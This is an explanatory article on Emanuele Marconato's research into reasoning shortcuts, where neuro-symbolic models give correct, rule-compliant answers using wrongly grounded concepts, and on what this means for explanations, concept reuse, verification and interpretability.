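# Emanuele Marconato on reasoning shortcuts, trust and interpretability

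## Marconato's claim and the models it concerns

Emanuele Marconato is a machine-learning researcher at the University of Trento in Italy. He and his co-authors argue that an AI model can give the right answer every time, and obey every rule its designers gave it, even when the meanings of the concepts it uses to reach the answer don't match their names. They call this a reasoning shortcut. If they are right, correct answers alone cannot show that a model's "pedestrian" concept tracks pedestrians.

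Marconato trained as a physicist at Padua and Turin, then took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Trento and Pisa under Andrea Passerini and Stefano Teso, who have co-authored most of his work on shortcuts. On his web page, he says he studies the learning of concepts, symbols and representations, mostly in terms of identifiability, the question of when a perfect fit to the data guarantees the right concepts. He also announces a move to the University of Copenhagen there, but a preprint dated 7 August 2026 (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) still lists his affiliation as Trento.

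### How a neuro-symbolic predictor works

The argument starts from neuro-symbolic predictors, models that join a neural network to a set of logical rules. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a self-driving car. A neural network, called the concept extractor, turns a dashcam image into probabilities for a few concepts, which are human-readable properties of the scene. It might give, for example, 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". The inference layer then applies the prior knowledge, meaning the rules that the designers wrote in advance, and outputs a label, "stop" or "go". The only rule in this example is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go.

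In the probabilistic version of this design, the probability of a label is the total probability of all the concept combinations that lead to it under the rules:

p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x)

Here x is the image, c a combination of concept values, y the label and K the prior knowledge. The car may go only if there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. If we treat the concepts as independent and use the numbers above, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" has probability 0.92. Training adjusts the concept extractor to make the correct label more probable on each example.

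Training data are usually annotated only with the correct label, because concept annotations are expensive. The full version of BDD-OIA, the collection of driving scenes the example comes from, has four possible actions but 21 concepts, and someone would have to mark all 21 for every frame. Developers therefore mostly skip concept supervision, so training shapes the concepts only through their effect on the final answer.

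Predictors handle the rules in different ways. The best-known probabilistic system, the programming language DeepProbLog, computes the sum above and gives any rule-breaking label a probability of exactly zero. The Semantic Loss puts the rules into a training penalty and drops them after training. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Abductive Learning starts from the correct label, searches the concept combinations that would produce it for the one closest to the network's current output, and trains the network on that combination. When the concept extractor is certain, all four agree, because each outputs a label that follows from the concepts by ordinary logic, so the problem is not specific to any one of them.

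Marconato and colleagues list four promised benefits of such models. First, they perform as well as an ordinary neural network on images and other raw inputs. Second, they comply with the rules, in some designs with a guarantee, which matters where the rules encode safety requirements. Third, developers can reuse a trained concept extractor in another task. Fourth, the models are interpretable, because a user can trace a decision back through the concepts and the rule that fired. A shortcut leaves performance and compliance on the original task intact, but it can undermine reuse and interpretability, which depend on the concepts matching their names.

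### The driving example and the digit example

Suppose that, for the earlier driving rule, the concept extractor has learned to output "red light" whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". Only four kinds of scene need to be checked.

| Scene | Intended concepts | Shortcut concepts | Action in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
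| Red light only | red light | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | red light, pedestrian | red light | stop |

The faulty model drives exactly as well as the sound one, and training does not push it towards reading the scene correctly. For a scene with a pedestrian and no red light, an extractor that gives 0.9 to "pedestrian" and 0.2 to "red light" makes "stop" 92% probable. Swapping the two numbers leaves that probability unchanged, so the two extractors get the same score. Abductive Learning does no better. If the network outputs "red light" for the pedestrian, that already yields "stop", so the closest combination consistent with the label is the network's original, wrong output, and training reinforces it.

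The second example uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The model sees two digit images and has to predict their sum. The concepts are the two digits, the rule is ordinary addition, and the training labels give only the sum. Suppose the training set has just two examples, an image of 4 and an image of 5 with the label 9, and an image of 3 and an image of 2 with the label 5. A model that reads every digit correctly fits these labels, but so does one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six pairs add up to 5, so sixty readings of the four images get both sums right, and fifty-nine of them are wrong.

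The problem is easy to miss because a programmer who writes a rule about a variable called "pedestrian" normally also decides what that variable refers to. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the programmer only names the variable, and what it refers to is learned in training. Marconato and colleagues point out that training may not even settle which image's digit a variable refers to. A network that sees both images at once could store the left digit in the variables meant for the right one and vice versa, and every sum would still be correct.

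### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

Informally, a reasoning shortcut occurs when a neuro-symbolic predictor gives accurate labels that comply with the prior knowledge but uses wrongly grounded concepts to do so. Grounding is the link between a concept in the model and the thing in the world that its name refers to.

The first half separates shortcuts from ordinary errors. A network that misses pedestrians at dusk will sometimes output "go" when the correct label is "stop". These mistakes lower the training score, and more pictures taken at dusk should help. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "shortcut" for wrong concepts that already achieve the best possible training score, so better optimisation cannot improve it.

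Reasoning shortcuts also differ from what machine-learning researchers ordinarily call a shortcut, which is reliance on a spurious cue in the data. For example, some classifiers respond to a watermark, the background of a picture or text printed on an X-ray scan. These classifiers rely on the wrong part of the input, whereas the driving model does detect pedestrians, as it must for the car to stop for them, but gives them the wrong label. The rule allows this because it treats pedestrians and red lights as interchangeable.

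A reasoning shortcut can therefore survive conditions that would seem to exclude it. The table above covers every combination of red lights and pedestrians, and its labels and rule are correct, yet the faulty model still gets every label right. The digit example is weaker in this respect because its shortcut depends largely on gaps in the data. If the network processes each image separately, one more training example, two images of 4 with the label 8, would force it to read 4 as 4. Marconato and colleagues accept that biased sampling can cause reasoning shortcuts, as it causes ordinary ones, but they claim that data are only one of several causes. The line between the two kinds of shortcut is therefore less sharp in practice than in the definitions.

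None of this shows that a model must end up with a shortcut, because the rule and the labels allow both the correct reading and the faulty one.

### Where the idea came from

The underlying question is how symbols in a system come to mean anything without a person to interpret them, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. He distinguished discrimination, giving different symbols to different things, from identification, giving each thing the symbol that stands for it. A system that keeps horses and cats apart but calls the horses "cat" discriminates without identifying. A model with a reasoning shortcut likewise discriminates well enough for its task but does not identify.

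Builders of neuro-symbolic systems ran into the effect before anyone had named it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a version of the digit task in which the model is given three images and trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) had already countered this kind of collapse in one digit task by adding a penalty that is largest when the network gives the same digit for every image and zero when its outputs are spread evenly over all the digits.

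A related failure occurred in SATNet, a system that learns logical rules from examples and was known for solving Sudoku puzzles from pictures. In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, which dates from 2020, Chang, Flokas and Lipson (2023) removed the intermediate labels that told the system which digit each image showed, and its accuracy on the visual puzzles fell to 0%. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) restored full accuracy without such labels by first training the system on the images alone. The 2026 overview counts the SATNet results among early observations of reasoning shortcuts. This is a little generous, because a model that solves no puzzles fails the half of the definition that requires right answers. The SATNet work did show that rules and final answers may not be enough to ground the symbols.

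Marconato came to the problem through continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. In 2022, he and five co-authors published a paper on how models that predict concepts forget them over such a series. That study used no prior knowledge. The same group added rules in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023), and found that the rules helped the model remember but did not reliably determine what the concepts meant. They called this failure a reasoning shortcut.

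One of their data sets starts with four kinds of sum over even digits: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. Someone who reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7 gets all four right. Marconato and colleagues report that DeepProbLog acquires a shortcut on these data. In their first theorem, they prove that training reaches its best score exactly when the predicted concepts satisfy the rules on every example, whether or not they are the true concepts.

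Marconato and his colleagues described their 2023 work as the first on shortcuts of this kind. Stammer and colleagues had already studied shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models in 2021, but they assumed that the concepts themselves were sound. In 2019 Jiang and Bansal had used the phrase "reasoning shortcut" for a different fault, in which question-answering models match keywords instead of combining several pieces of evidence. The 2023 work was new in treating wrong concepts behind right answers as a general problem with causes of its own.

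Later that year, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gave a general treatment of reasoning shortcuts, with a formal definition, a way of counting them and an analysis of possible remedies. It concluded that its results cast doubt on the trustworthiness and interpretability of existing neuro-symbolic models. Marconato (2023) gave a contributed talk under the same title at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. The recording, dated 28 July, credits Marconato, Teso and Vergari (2023) as speakers.

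In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Concepts with the Right Semantics*, Marconato (2025) describes how a model can learn concepts with the correct meaning from data as a key open problem. He treats reasoning shortcuts as one obstacle to this, alongside the question of how to test the quality of the concepts a model has learned. The overview, a 63-page paper with nine authors, followed in July 2026 in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. It brings together work by several groups, some of which had analysed the problem with different mathematics.

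By then researchers outside the group had taken up the idea. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) restates the definition and the driving example as the starting point for an algebraic study of the rules. Marra and colleagues also retell the driving example in their report on a workshop of the French research organisation CNRS. They name two major challenges for the field: shared meaning between the neural and the symbolic parts, and the amount of computation required.

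## Why correct answers do not fix what concepts mean

Marconato and his co-authors claim that, for many tasks, the rules and labels together don't contain enough information to pick out the intended concepts, however much data there is. If so, the driving model that reads pedestrians as red lights may not just be the result of an unlucky training run.

### The proof

Rules can give the same label for different combinations of concepts. Under the driving rule, "pedestrian only" and "red light only" both give "stop". Suppose one extractor reads every scene correctly, and a second differs only in that it outputs "red light only" wherever the first outputs "pedestrian only". The inference layer derives the same label from both extractors on every image. Since the training score depends only on the probability the model gives the correct label on each example, the two extractors score the same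 on any training set, however large.

Marconato and colleagues generalize this in their 2026 overview. If the rules give two combinations of concepts the same label, an incorrect extractor can also score perfectly, even with infinite data and flawless rules. In statistical terms, the concepts are not identifiable.

The construction can fail only if the rules give every combination of concept values its own label or the network cannot compute the second extractor. The first is impossible in the full BDD-OIA driving data, because 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2,097,152 combinations and four yes-or-no actions have only 16.

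### Counting the readings that fit

To find out how many wrong extractors a task allows, it helps to forget about pixels. A concept remapping is a function, written α, that says which combination of concepts the model outputs for each true combination. A correct model has the identity as its remapping, since it outputs what is there. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved that the number of remappings that fit the training data perfectly is

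Σ_{α ∈ A} 1{ ⋀_{g ∈ supp(G)} β_K(α(g)) = β_K(g) }

In this formula, g is a true combination of concepts, and supp(G) is the set of combinations that occur in the training data. The function β_K applies the prior knowledge K to a combination and returns the label. A is the set of remappings that the extractor can learn. The symbol ⋀ means "for all", and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore counts the remappings whose concepts lead to the right label for every combination in the training data.

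This total includes the identity, which is the intended solution. Subtracting one for it, as the 2026 overview does, leaves the number of shortcuts.

Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and the data include all four combinations of the two. Each combination can be mapped to any of the four, so there are 4^4 = 256 remappings. Three combinations give "stop" (pedestrian, red light, both), and the model can read each of them as any of the three without changing the answer. Only the empty road gives "go", so the model has to read it correctly. That leaves 3^3 × 1 = 27 remappings that give the right answer for every scene. One of them reads every scene correctly, and the other 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut never outputs "pedestrian", and another swaps pedestrians and red lights throughout.

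In general, if the data cover every combination of concepts and the extractor can learn any remapping, each label shared by M combinations multiplies the number of remappings that fit by M^M. Adding a third concept that the rule ignores, "green light", leaves two combinations for "go" and six for "stop", so 2^2 × 6^6 = 186,624 remappings fit. For the choice between driving on and stopping in the full BDD-OIA rules, Marconato and colleagues calculate 7^7 × 280^280 remappings, a number with 692 digits.

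The second example is exclusive-or on two bits, where the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The combinations 00 and 11 share the label 0, while 01 and 10 share the label 1. This gives 2^2 × 2^2 = 16 remappings that fit the labels, and all but the correct one are shortcuts, which makes 15. If the model has to process each bit separately, it can keep a bit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1, so there are 16 ways to treat the pair. Only keeping both bits and flipping both preserve the label, so flipping both is the one remaining shortcut.

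### Four factors behind the count

Marconato and colleagues use the formula to identify four causes of shortcuts: the rules, the coverage of the data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor.

The rules have the most direct effect on how many shortcuts are possible. With two concepts C₁ and C₂ that are each 0 or 1, the label "C₁ or C₂" allows 26 shortcuts, as in the driving case. If the label is 2C₁ + C₂ instead, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, and no shortcut is possible as long as all four occur in the data.

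Each combination missing from the data removes a condition on how the model can read scenes. If no training scene shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the model can then read that scene in four ways instead of three, so 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 remappings fit the data and 35 are shortcuts. Nine of them read the missing scene as an empty road, and would output "go" the first time it came up. Extra data can also exclude every wrong reading. In the digit example with the two sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 does this if the network reads each image on its own. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces 5 to be read as 5, which fixes 4 and 3, and 3 fixes 2.

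Which remappings fit the data depends on the training objective. If the model also has to redraw each image from its concepts, it can no longer give two different scenes the same reading, because the reading would not determine which scene to draw. The three "stop" scenes then need three different readings, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 remappings. Five of these are shortcuts, including the swap of pedestrians and red lights.

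Architecture determines which remappings are in A. In digit addition with all 100 pairs of digits in the data, about 4.7 × 10^78 remappings fit if the network takes both images as input at once. If one network processes each digit separately, only the identity fits, because two equal digits c sum to 2c, which determines c. But the digits already come as separate images, whereas a pedestrian and a traffic light share a frame. A network that processes the whole frame can use either object for either concept unless someone has separated the objects beforehand.

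### When the extractor is unsure

All these counts concern deterministic shortcuts, in which the extractor assigns a probability of 1 to a wrong combination of concepts. Different architectures share these shortcuts because they all follow ordinary logic when the extractor's output is certain. If the combination leads to the correct label, DeepProbLog gives that label a probability of 1, the Semantic Loss penalty is zero, and the degree of truth in a Logic Tensor Network is 1. These are the best values the methods can reach, so switching between methods doesn't remove a deterministic shortcut.

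An extractor can also split its probability between correct and incorrect concepts. For a scene with only a pedestrian, it might give "red light only" and "pedestrian only" a probability of 0.5 each. Both lead to "stop", so under probabilistic logic "stop" still has probability 1 and training does not penalise the split. A single deterministic shortcut can therefore be mixed with the correct concepts in infinitely many proportions, although a system that treats its concepts as independent, as DeepProbLog usually does, cannot represent all of these mixtures. Training a Logic Tensor Network with its default operators does penalise this particular split, because the network computes "a or b" as a + b − ab, which is 0.75 when both are 0.5.

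In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues prove that a task with no deterministic shortcuts has no mixed ones either, if the inference layer meets a condition they call extremality. The condition requires that when two combinations of concepts lead to different labels, any mixture of them gives its most probable label a lower probability than at least one of the combinations gives its own. In digit addition, the pair (0, 1) gives the sum 1 with certainty and (0, 2) gives 2 with certainty, while an even mixture gives each sum a probability of 0.5.

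Under extremality, a model scores lower if it puts any probability on a combination of concepts that leads to a wrong label. A model with the best possible score can therefore mix only combinations that lead to the right label. Choosing one combination from each mixture produces a deterministic remapping that also fits. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, the identity is the only such remapping, so there is nothing to mix and every model with a perfect fit has the correct concepts. Probabilistic logic and Logic Tensor Networks with standard fuzzy operators satisfy extremality. A layer that rounded to the most probable combination before applying the rules would not, because a 60/40 mixture would score as well as certainty.

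### What the proofs assume

The non-identifiability proof makes two fairly weak assumptions, that the label depends on the input only through the true concepts and that the network is flexible enough to compute the alternative extractor. The counting and identifiability theorems also assume that every input shows its true concepts unambiguously, that the model's list of concepts is the true list, and that the rules are complete, so that each combination of concepts has exactly one label.

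These conditions hold for digit addition. They seem less likely to hold on a real road, where a van may half hide a pedestrian and traffic rules often permit more than one action. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that if a combination of concepts can have more than one label, there may be mixed solutions with no connection to the deterministic ones, and these may even be the only optimal solutions. A count of zero deterministic shortcuts would then no longer give much assurance that the model has learned the intended concepts.

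I think the flexible network is the premise most open to challenge.

 

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023), replace it with a network that reads each of k items separately and in the same way. As Marconato and colleagues present the result, the rules must also give a different label for each possible item when all k items are the same. Digit addition meets this condition because, for example, 3 + 3 and 7 + 7 have different sums, but exclusive-or does not, because 00 and 11 both give 0.

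If the rules pass the test, the concept error shrinks at least as fast as the k-th root of the label error, up to a constant. For two digits this is the square root, so cutting the label error a hundredfold cuts the bound on the concept error only tenfold. Wang and his co-authors also derive how many training examples are enough for a given accuracy. If the rules fail the test, a model can predict every label correctly and still get every concept wrong.

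The guarantee also depends on coverage, because the test concerns items that are all the same. The four even-digit sums in the continual learning work include no pair of equal digits, and even a network that reads each digit separately can satisfy them in six ways, five of which are wrong.

Yang, Wei, Shao and colleagues, in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), keep the flexible network and reach a much bleaker result. They measure how informative the rules are by the average number of concept combinations that a label excludes. In the driving example, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one. They prove that unless every label excludes all combinations but one, some extractor has zero label error and unbounded concept error. The concept error is unbounded because they define it as the negative logarithm of the probability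 that the model gives to the true concepts, which goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero. If it were measured as the share of concepts that are wrong, it could not exceed 100%.

The two results don't conflict, because they concern different networks. They also explain why digit-addition systems often do learn the right digits. This is guaranteed when one network reads each digit separately and the data are complete. The overview lists extending this guarantee to less restricted networks as an open problem.

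### When the model learns the rules too

The discussion so far assumes that the rules are given and correct. Concept-based models first predict concepts and then learn the rules that map them to a label, so those rules can also be wrong.

This requires a more lenient standard for the concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues accept a model if its concepts match the true ones up to a one-to-one renaming and its rules undo the renaming. For example, a model may label every 3 as 7 and every 7 as 3, as long as its rules make the same swap. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that reaches the best possible training score but fails this standard because its concepts, its rules or both are wrong.

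Their main example is predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd. Suppose the digits in each training pair are both even, both odd, or odd then even, but never even then odd. A model can then learn concepts and a rule that are both simpler than the intended ones and both wrong. It reduces each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and subtracts the second from the first. This gives the correct label for every training pair (0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1), but for a 2 followed by a 7 it gives −1, which is not a possible label.

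Learning the rules allows many more shortcuts. For this task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 joint shortcuts when the model also learns it. Their identifiability theorem extends to learned rules. If there are no deterministic joint shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies extremality, a perfect fit guarantees acceptable concepts and rules.

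They then trained several models on four tasks without concept supervision. The table compares DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules, with a concept bottleneck model, a standard concept-based design that had to learn the rules. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, averaged over five runs. Clevr consists of computer-generated scenes with simple objects.

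| Task | Rules | Labels | Concepts | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Digit addition | learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Odd or even sum | given | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Odd or even sum | learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Clevr | given | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Clevr | learned | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| BDD-OIA | given | 0.69 | 0.44 | – |
| BDD-OIA | learned | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

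Digit addition is the control. It has no shortcuts of either kind when the network reads the digits separately, and the network learns the correct concepts. The odd-or-even task uses the same kind of images, but its labels give much less information, and concept accuracy drops sharply while the predicted labels stay mostly correct. This is good evidence for the theory. The BDD-OIA rows are weaker evidence because their label scores, all below 0.7, are far from the perfect fit that the definition of a shortcut requires. Some of these models' bad concepts may simply be the result of poor learning.

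The models also tended to merge concepts. On the odd-or-even task, two of the other systems that learned their rules had a collapse score of 0.80, the score a model would get if it used only two of the ten digit values. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple solutions. They tested on the concept bottleneck model three remedies that need no annotations. None improved its concepts or rules, although contrastive learning did reduce the merging.

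In a final experiment, they trained the bottleneck model on the three kinds of digit pair from the subtraction example and tested it on the missing kind, an even digit followed by an odd one. Its label score fell from 0.99 to 0.01, far worse than guessing, as expected of a model that has learned a definite but wrong rule. Also training it on the correct rules left the score at 0.01. Full concept supervision alone raised it to 0.40, and only using both raised it to 0.97. Even with both, the learned rules scored just 0.69 on the unseen pairs, and this score varied widely between runs.

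## What wrong concepts do to explanations, reuse and verification

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues accept that a model with shortcuts can still be usable. The driving model that classifies pedestrians as red lights is adequate for anyone who only wants accurate, rule-compliant answers on data like the training data.

However, DeepProbLog complies with the rules only in the sense that its answer is guaranteed to follow from the concepts it has predicted, and those concepts may not match what is on the road. A mismatch matters when someone reads the concepts as an explanation, attaches new rules to them, or uses them to state a property that a verifier should prove.

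### Explanations

Suppose the camera shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. The faulty model stops, and if a passenger asks why, the system traces the decision back to the concept that triggered the rule and reports a red light. This describes the computation accurately, since the "red light" concept did cause the stop, but there is no red light. An engineer cannot tell from the report that the model lacks a working pedestrian concept.

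Marconato and colleagues support this point with the example, not with a study of people reading explanations. The point needs little further evidence, because the explanation consists of the predicted concepts. In the odd-or-even experiment, DeepProbLog predicted the labels almost perfectly but the concepts poorly, so many of its explanations must have named the wrong digits.

### Reuse

Suppose a company moves the faulty extractor from a car to an ambulance and adds a rule that in an emergency, the vehicle may go if there is no pedestrian, even at a red light. During an emergency, a pedestrian steps into the road. The extractor outputs "red light" and not "pedestrian", so the ambulance drives at the pedestrian, even though the rule explicitly protects pedestrians and the inference layer applies it correctly.

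The harm depends on which shortcut the model learns. Of the 26 that the original driving rule allows, 15 classify at least one of the two scenes with a pedestrian as "red light only", which would make the ambulance drive at the pedestrian. Another 8 would only make it wait at red lights it is allowed to cross, and 3 would not change its behaviour. Training on the original task gives no reason to expect one of these 3 harmless shortcuts.

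Marconato and colleagues tested the mechanism behind the ambulance thought experiment in their 2023 work on continual learning. They built three series of tasks and compared eight training strategies, including several standard ones that replay stored examples from earlier tasks. Their own strategy, COOL, also stores the concept probabilities that the earlier model gave for those examples, and penalises the new model for departing from them. They call this concept rehearsal. COOL is meant for use with a few examples whose concepts someone has annotated.

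The first series, a control with no shortcuts, consists of nine digit-addition tasks, each covering two consecutive sums. Without any concept annotations, DeepProbLog ended with 68.3% of labels and 81.3% of concepts correct under DER, the best of the standard strategies, and 71.9% and 84.5% under COOL. A concept bottleneck model, which had to learn addition, reached only 18.6% and 53.1% under DER, even with concept annotations for a tenth of its examples. So the rules help a model remember, provided that they determine the concepts.

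The other two series allow shortcuts. One begins with the four sums of even digits described earlier and continues with all sums of odd digits. In the other, the model sees two computer-generated objects and has to say whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Each of its five tasks uses two new colours and two new shapes. A model can therefore treat grey and green as one colour and red and blue as another, and still get every answer right as long as grey never appears next to green.

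To measure reuse, Marconato and colleagues tested the trained models on combinations from outside the training tasks, such as an odd digit with an even one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DeepProbLog with COOL and with DER++. DER++ is a standard strategy that replays old examples with their true labels and the earlier model's outputs.

| Series | Concept annotations | Strategy | Labels | Concepts | Labels on new combinations |
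|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | none | DER++ | 36.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Digits | none | COOL | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| Digits | 1% | DER++ | 76.8 | 49.0 | 5.9 |
| Digits | 1% | COOL | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| Objects | none | DER++ | 85.5 | 11.1 | 23.2 |
| Objects | none | COOL | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| Objects | 1% | DER++ | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 |
| Objects | 1% | COOL | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative. The two models do equally well on the tasks they were trained for, but one gets four times as many concepts right and is nearly three times as accurate on new combinations. On the digits, the model with worse concepts has higher label accuracy, so anyone choosing by label accuracy would pick the model that fails on new sums.

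Learning good concepts and keeping them takes both annotations and concept rehearsal. COOL without annotations preserves concepts that were wrong to begin with, while a model with annotations but no concept rehearsal learns good concepts for one task and corrupts them while learning the next. The 20.9% for DER++ on the objects is about what a model would score if it had the right concepts for only one task in five. COOL needed annotations on only about 12 images per task for the objects and 30 for the digits.

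Marconato and colleagues also prove that keeping a model's concepts stable limits how much worse it can get at earlier tasks. Whatever the rules are, the average loss on earlier tasks can rise by at most a constant times the total change in the concept probabilities on those tasks' examples, as long as the old and new models both give every correct label some probability.

This is good experimental evidence that wrong concepts damage reuse, but the benchmarks are small and artificial, and two of them were designed to contain shortcuts, so they can't show how often the damage occurs in practice. Also, the correct answer for every new combination of objects is "neither", which would inflate the score of a model biased towards that answer. The digit test doesn't have this weakness, and COOL's advantage there is just as clear.

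### Verification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has some property. Engineers express both the property and the network as logical formulas, and an automated reasoner checks whether they are compatible. This works well for properties of raw inputs, but nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Neuro-symbolic verification therefore takes the definition from a trained concept extractor, which may come from a third party.

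Suppose the property is "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian", and the faulty extractor never outputs "pedestrian". The verifier checks that the vehicle stops on every input for which the extractor outputs "pedestrian". Since there are no such inputs, the proof succeeds for any driving network, including one that never stops. Engineers could catch this case by checking that the extractor sometimes outputs "pedestrian". But if the extractor swaps "pedestrian" and "red light", that check passes, and the verifier proves only that the vehicle stops for red lights.

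Marconato and colleagues infer this harm from how verification works. They report no experiment in which a verifier certified an unsafe model because of a shortcut. Their reasoning seems sound, since a proof about a formula can't correct what its symbols refer to, but how often this would matter in practice is unknown.

### What Marconato means by interpretability

In each of these cases, a person takes a concept's name to mean one thing and the model uses it for something else. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) define interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with a specific human. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation, but it would mean nothing to many patients.

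Marconato and his co-authors prefer explanations that use concepts because those that highlight pixels are ambiguous. If a classifier highlights the pixels of a red sports car, the viewer can't tell whether it responded to the car, its colour or its sportiness. A concept removes this ambiguity only if it has the same meaning in the model as it does for the person, a condition they call alignment.

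Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, had already given a formal definition. They assume that each image results from a set of underlying factors and that the person understands some of these, such as hair colour and nose size in a portrait. The model's concepts are aligned with those factors if they meet two conditions:

- **Disentanglement:** each factor has a concept of its own, and fixing the factor is enough to fix the concept, whatever the other factors do.
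- **Monotonicity:** as the factor increases, the concept either only rises or only falls.

A concept that mixes hair colour with nose size fails the first condition. A concept that depends only on nose size but is high for both very small and very large noses meets the first condition but fails the second.

To measure disentanglement, the 2023 paper uses a quantity introduced by Suter and colleagues in 2019:

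d( p(M_j | do(G_i = g_i)), p(M_j | do(G_i = g_i, G_−i = g_−i)) )

Here M_j is one of the model's concepts, G_i is a factor and G_−i is all the other factors. "Do" means setting a factor by hand, and d measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The result is zero if changing the other factors has no effect on the concept once G_i is fixed. For full disentanglement, every concept needs some factor for which the result is always zero.

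The faulty car's "red light" concept fails this test because no single factor controls it. In a scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light, adding either one turns the concept on.

The same framework covers concept leakage, in which a concept carries information about something it isn't supposed to represent. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 by training a model on images of 4 and 5, annotated with both concepts. They then showed it the other eight digits and found that the activations of "4" and "5" predicted whether a digit was even or odd significantly better than chance.

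GlanceNets attributes the result to what varies in the training data. Only 4s and 5s appear there, but their features are statistically related to those of other digits, so concepts that capture 4 and 5 better also reveal more about the others. Annotating more 4s and 5s therefore makes leakage worse. The paper's proposed model instead rejects inputs that don't resemble its training data. In the later paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage is a failure of disentanglement and therefore of alignment. A concept can thus match every training annotation and still not be interpretable in their sense, so they consider concept accuracy an insufficient test.

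### Whose concepts are correct, and why not rename them?

The continual-learning paper offers a pragmatic standard for calling a concept wrong, even if interpretability depends on the person. Marconato and colleagues assume that the rules describe the world correctly, and count as correct the concepts that generated the data, because these give the right label in every task the model could meet. A model has the correct semantics if its most probable concepts match those concepts on all the data.

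This doesn't fit perfectly with the later view, since concepts that work in every task might still mean nothing to a patient. The two standards suit different purposes, because reuse and verification depend on what whoever wrote the rules meant, while explanations depend on what the reader understands. People may well disagree about whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, but nobody uses "red light" to mean "pedestrian". So the objection makes the boundary of a correct concept less precise, but it doesn't justify the shortcuts discussed here.

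Another objection is that developers could let the model learn any concepts, compare them with a few annotated examples and then rename them. This works if the model consistently swaps pedestrians and red lights. Such a model even meets the GlanceNets definition of alignment, which allows any concept to correspond to any factor.

Renaming fails when the model has merged several true concepts into one. If the model's "red light" concept activates for both pedestrians and red lights, renaming it can't separate the two. In the driving example, 21 of the 26 shortcuts merge at least two of the three "stop" scenes, so even a complete table translating the model's outputs into true scenes could repair only the other five. Marconato and colleagues consider it unlikely that a model will learn renamable concepts by chance, and the merging that Bortolotti and colleagues observed supports this view.

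### The link to AI safety

Marconato's doctoral thesis is subtitled *Reasoning Shortcuts and Human-Machine Alignment*. He uses "alignment" to mean agreement about concepts, which the thesis abstract connects with explanation and trust. In AI safety, the word usually means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. A model could be aligned in Marconato's sense and still pursue a harmful goal.

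His work is relevant to safety mainly when rules encode safety requirements, because a model that learns a shortcut can satisfy those rules with symbols that refer to the wrong things.

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The agent moves around a Minecraft-inspired grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. It receives its task as a formal specification but has to learn from images and rewards which object each symbol refers to. If the task is to reach the pickaxe and the gem, in either order, before the door, the agent can swap the meanings of "pickaxe" and "gem" without losing any reward.

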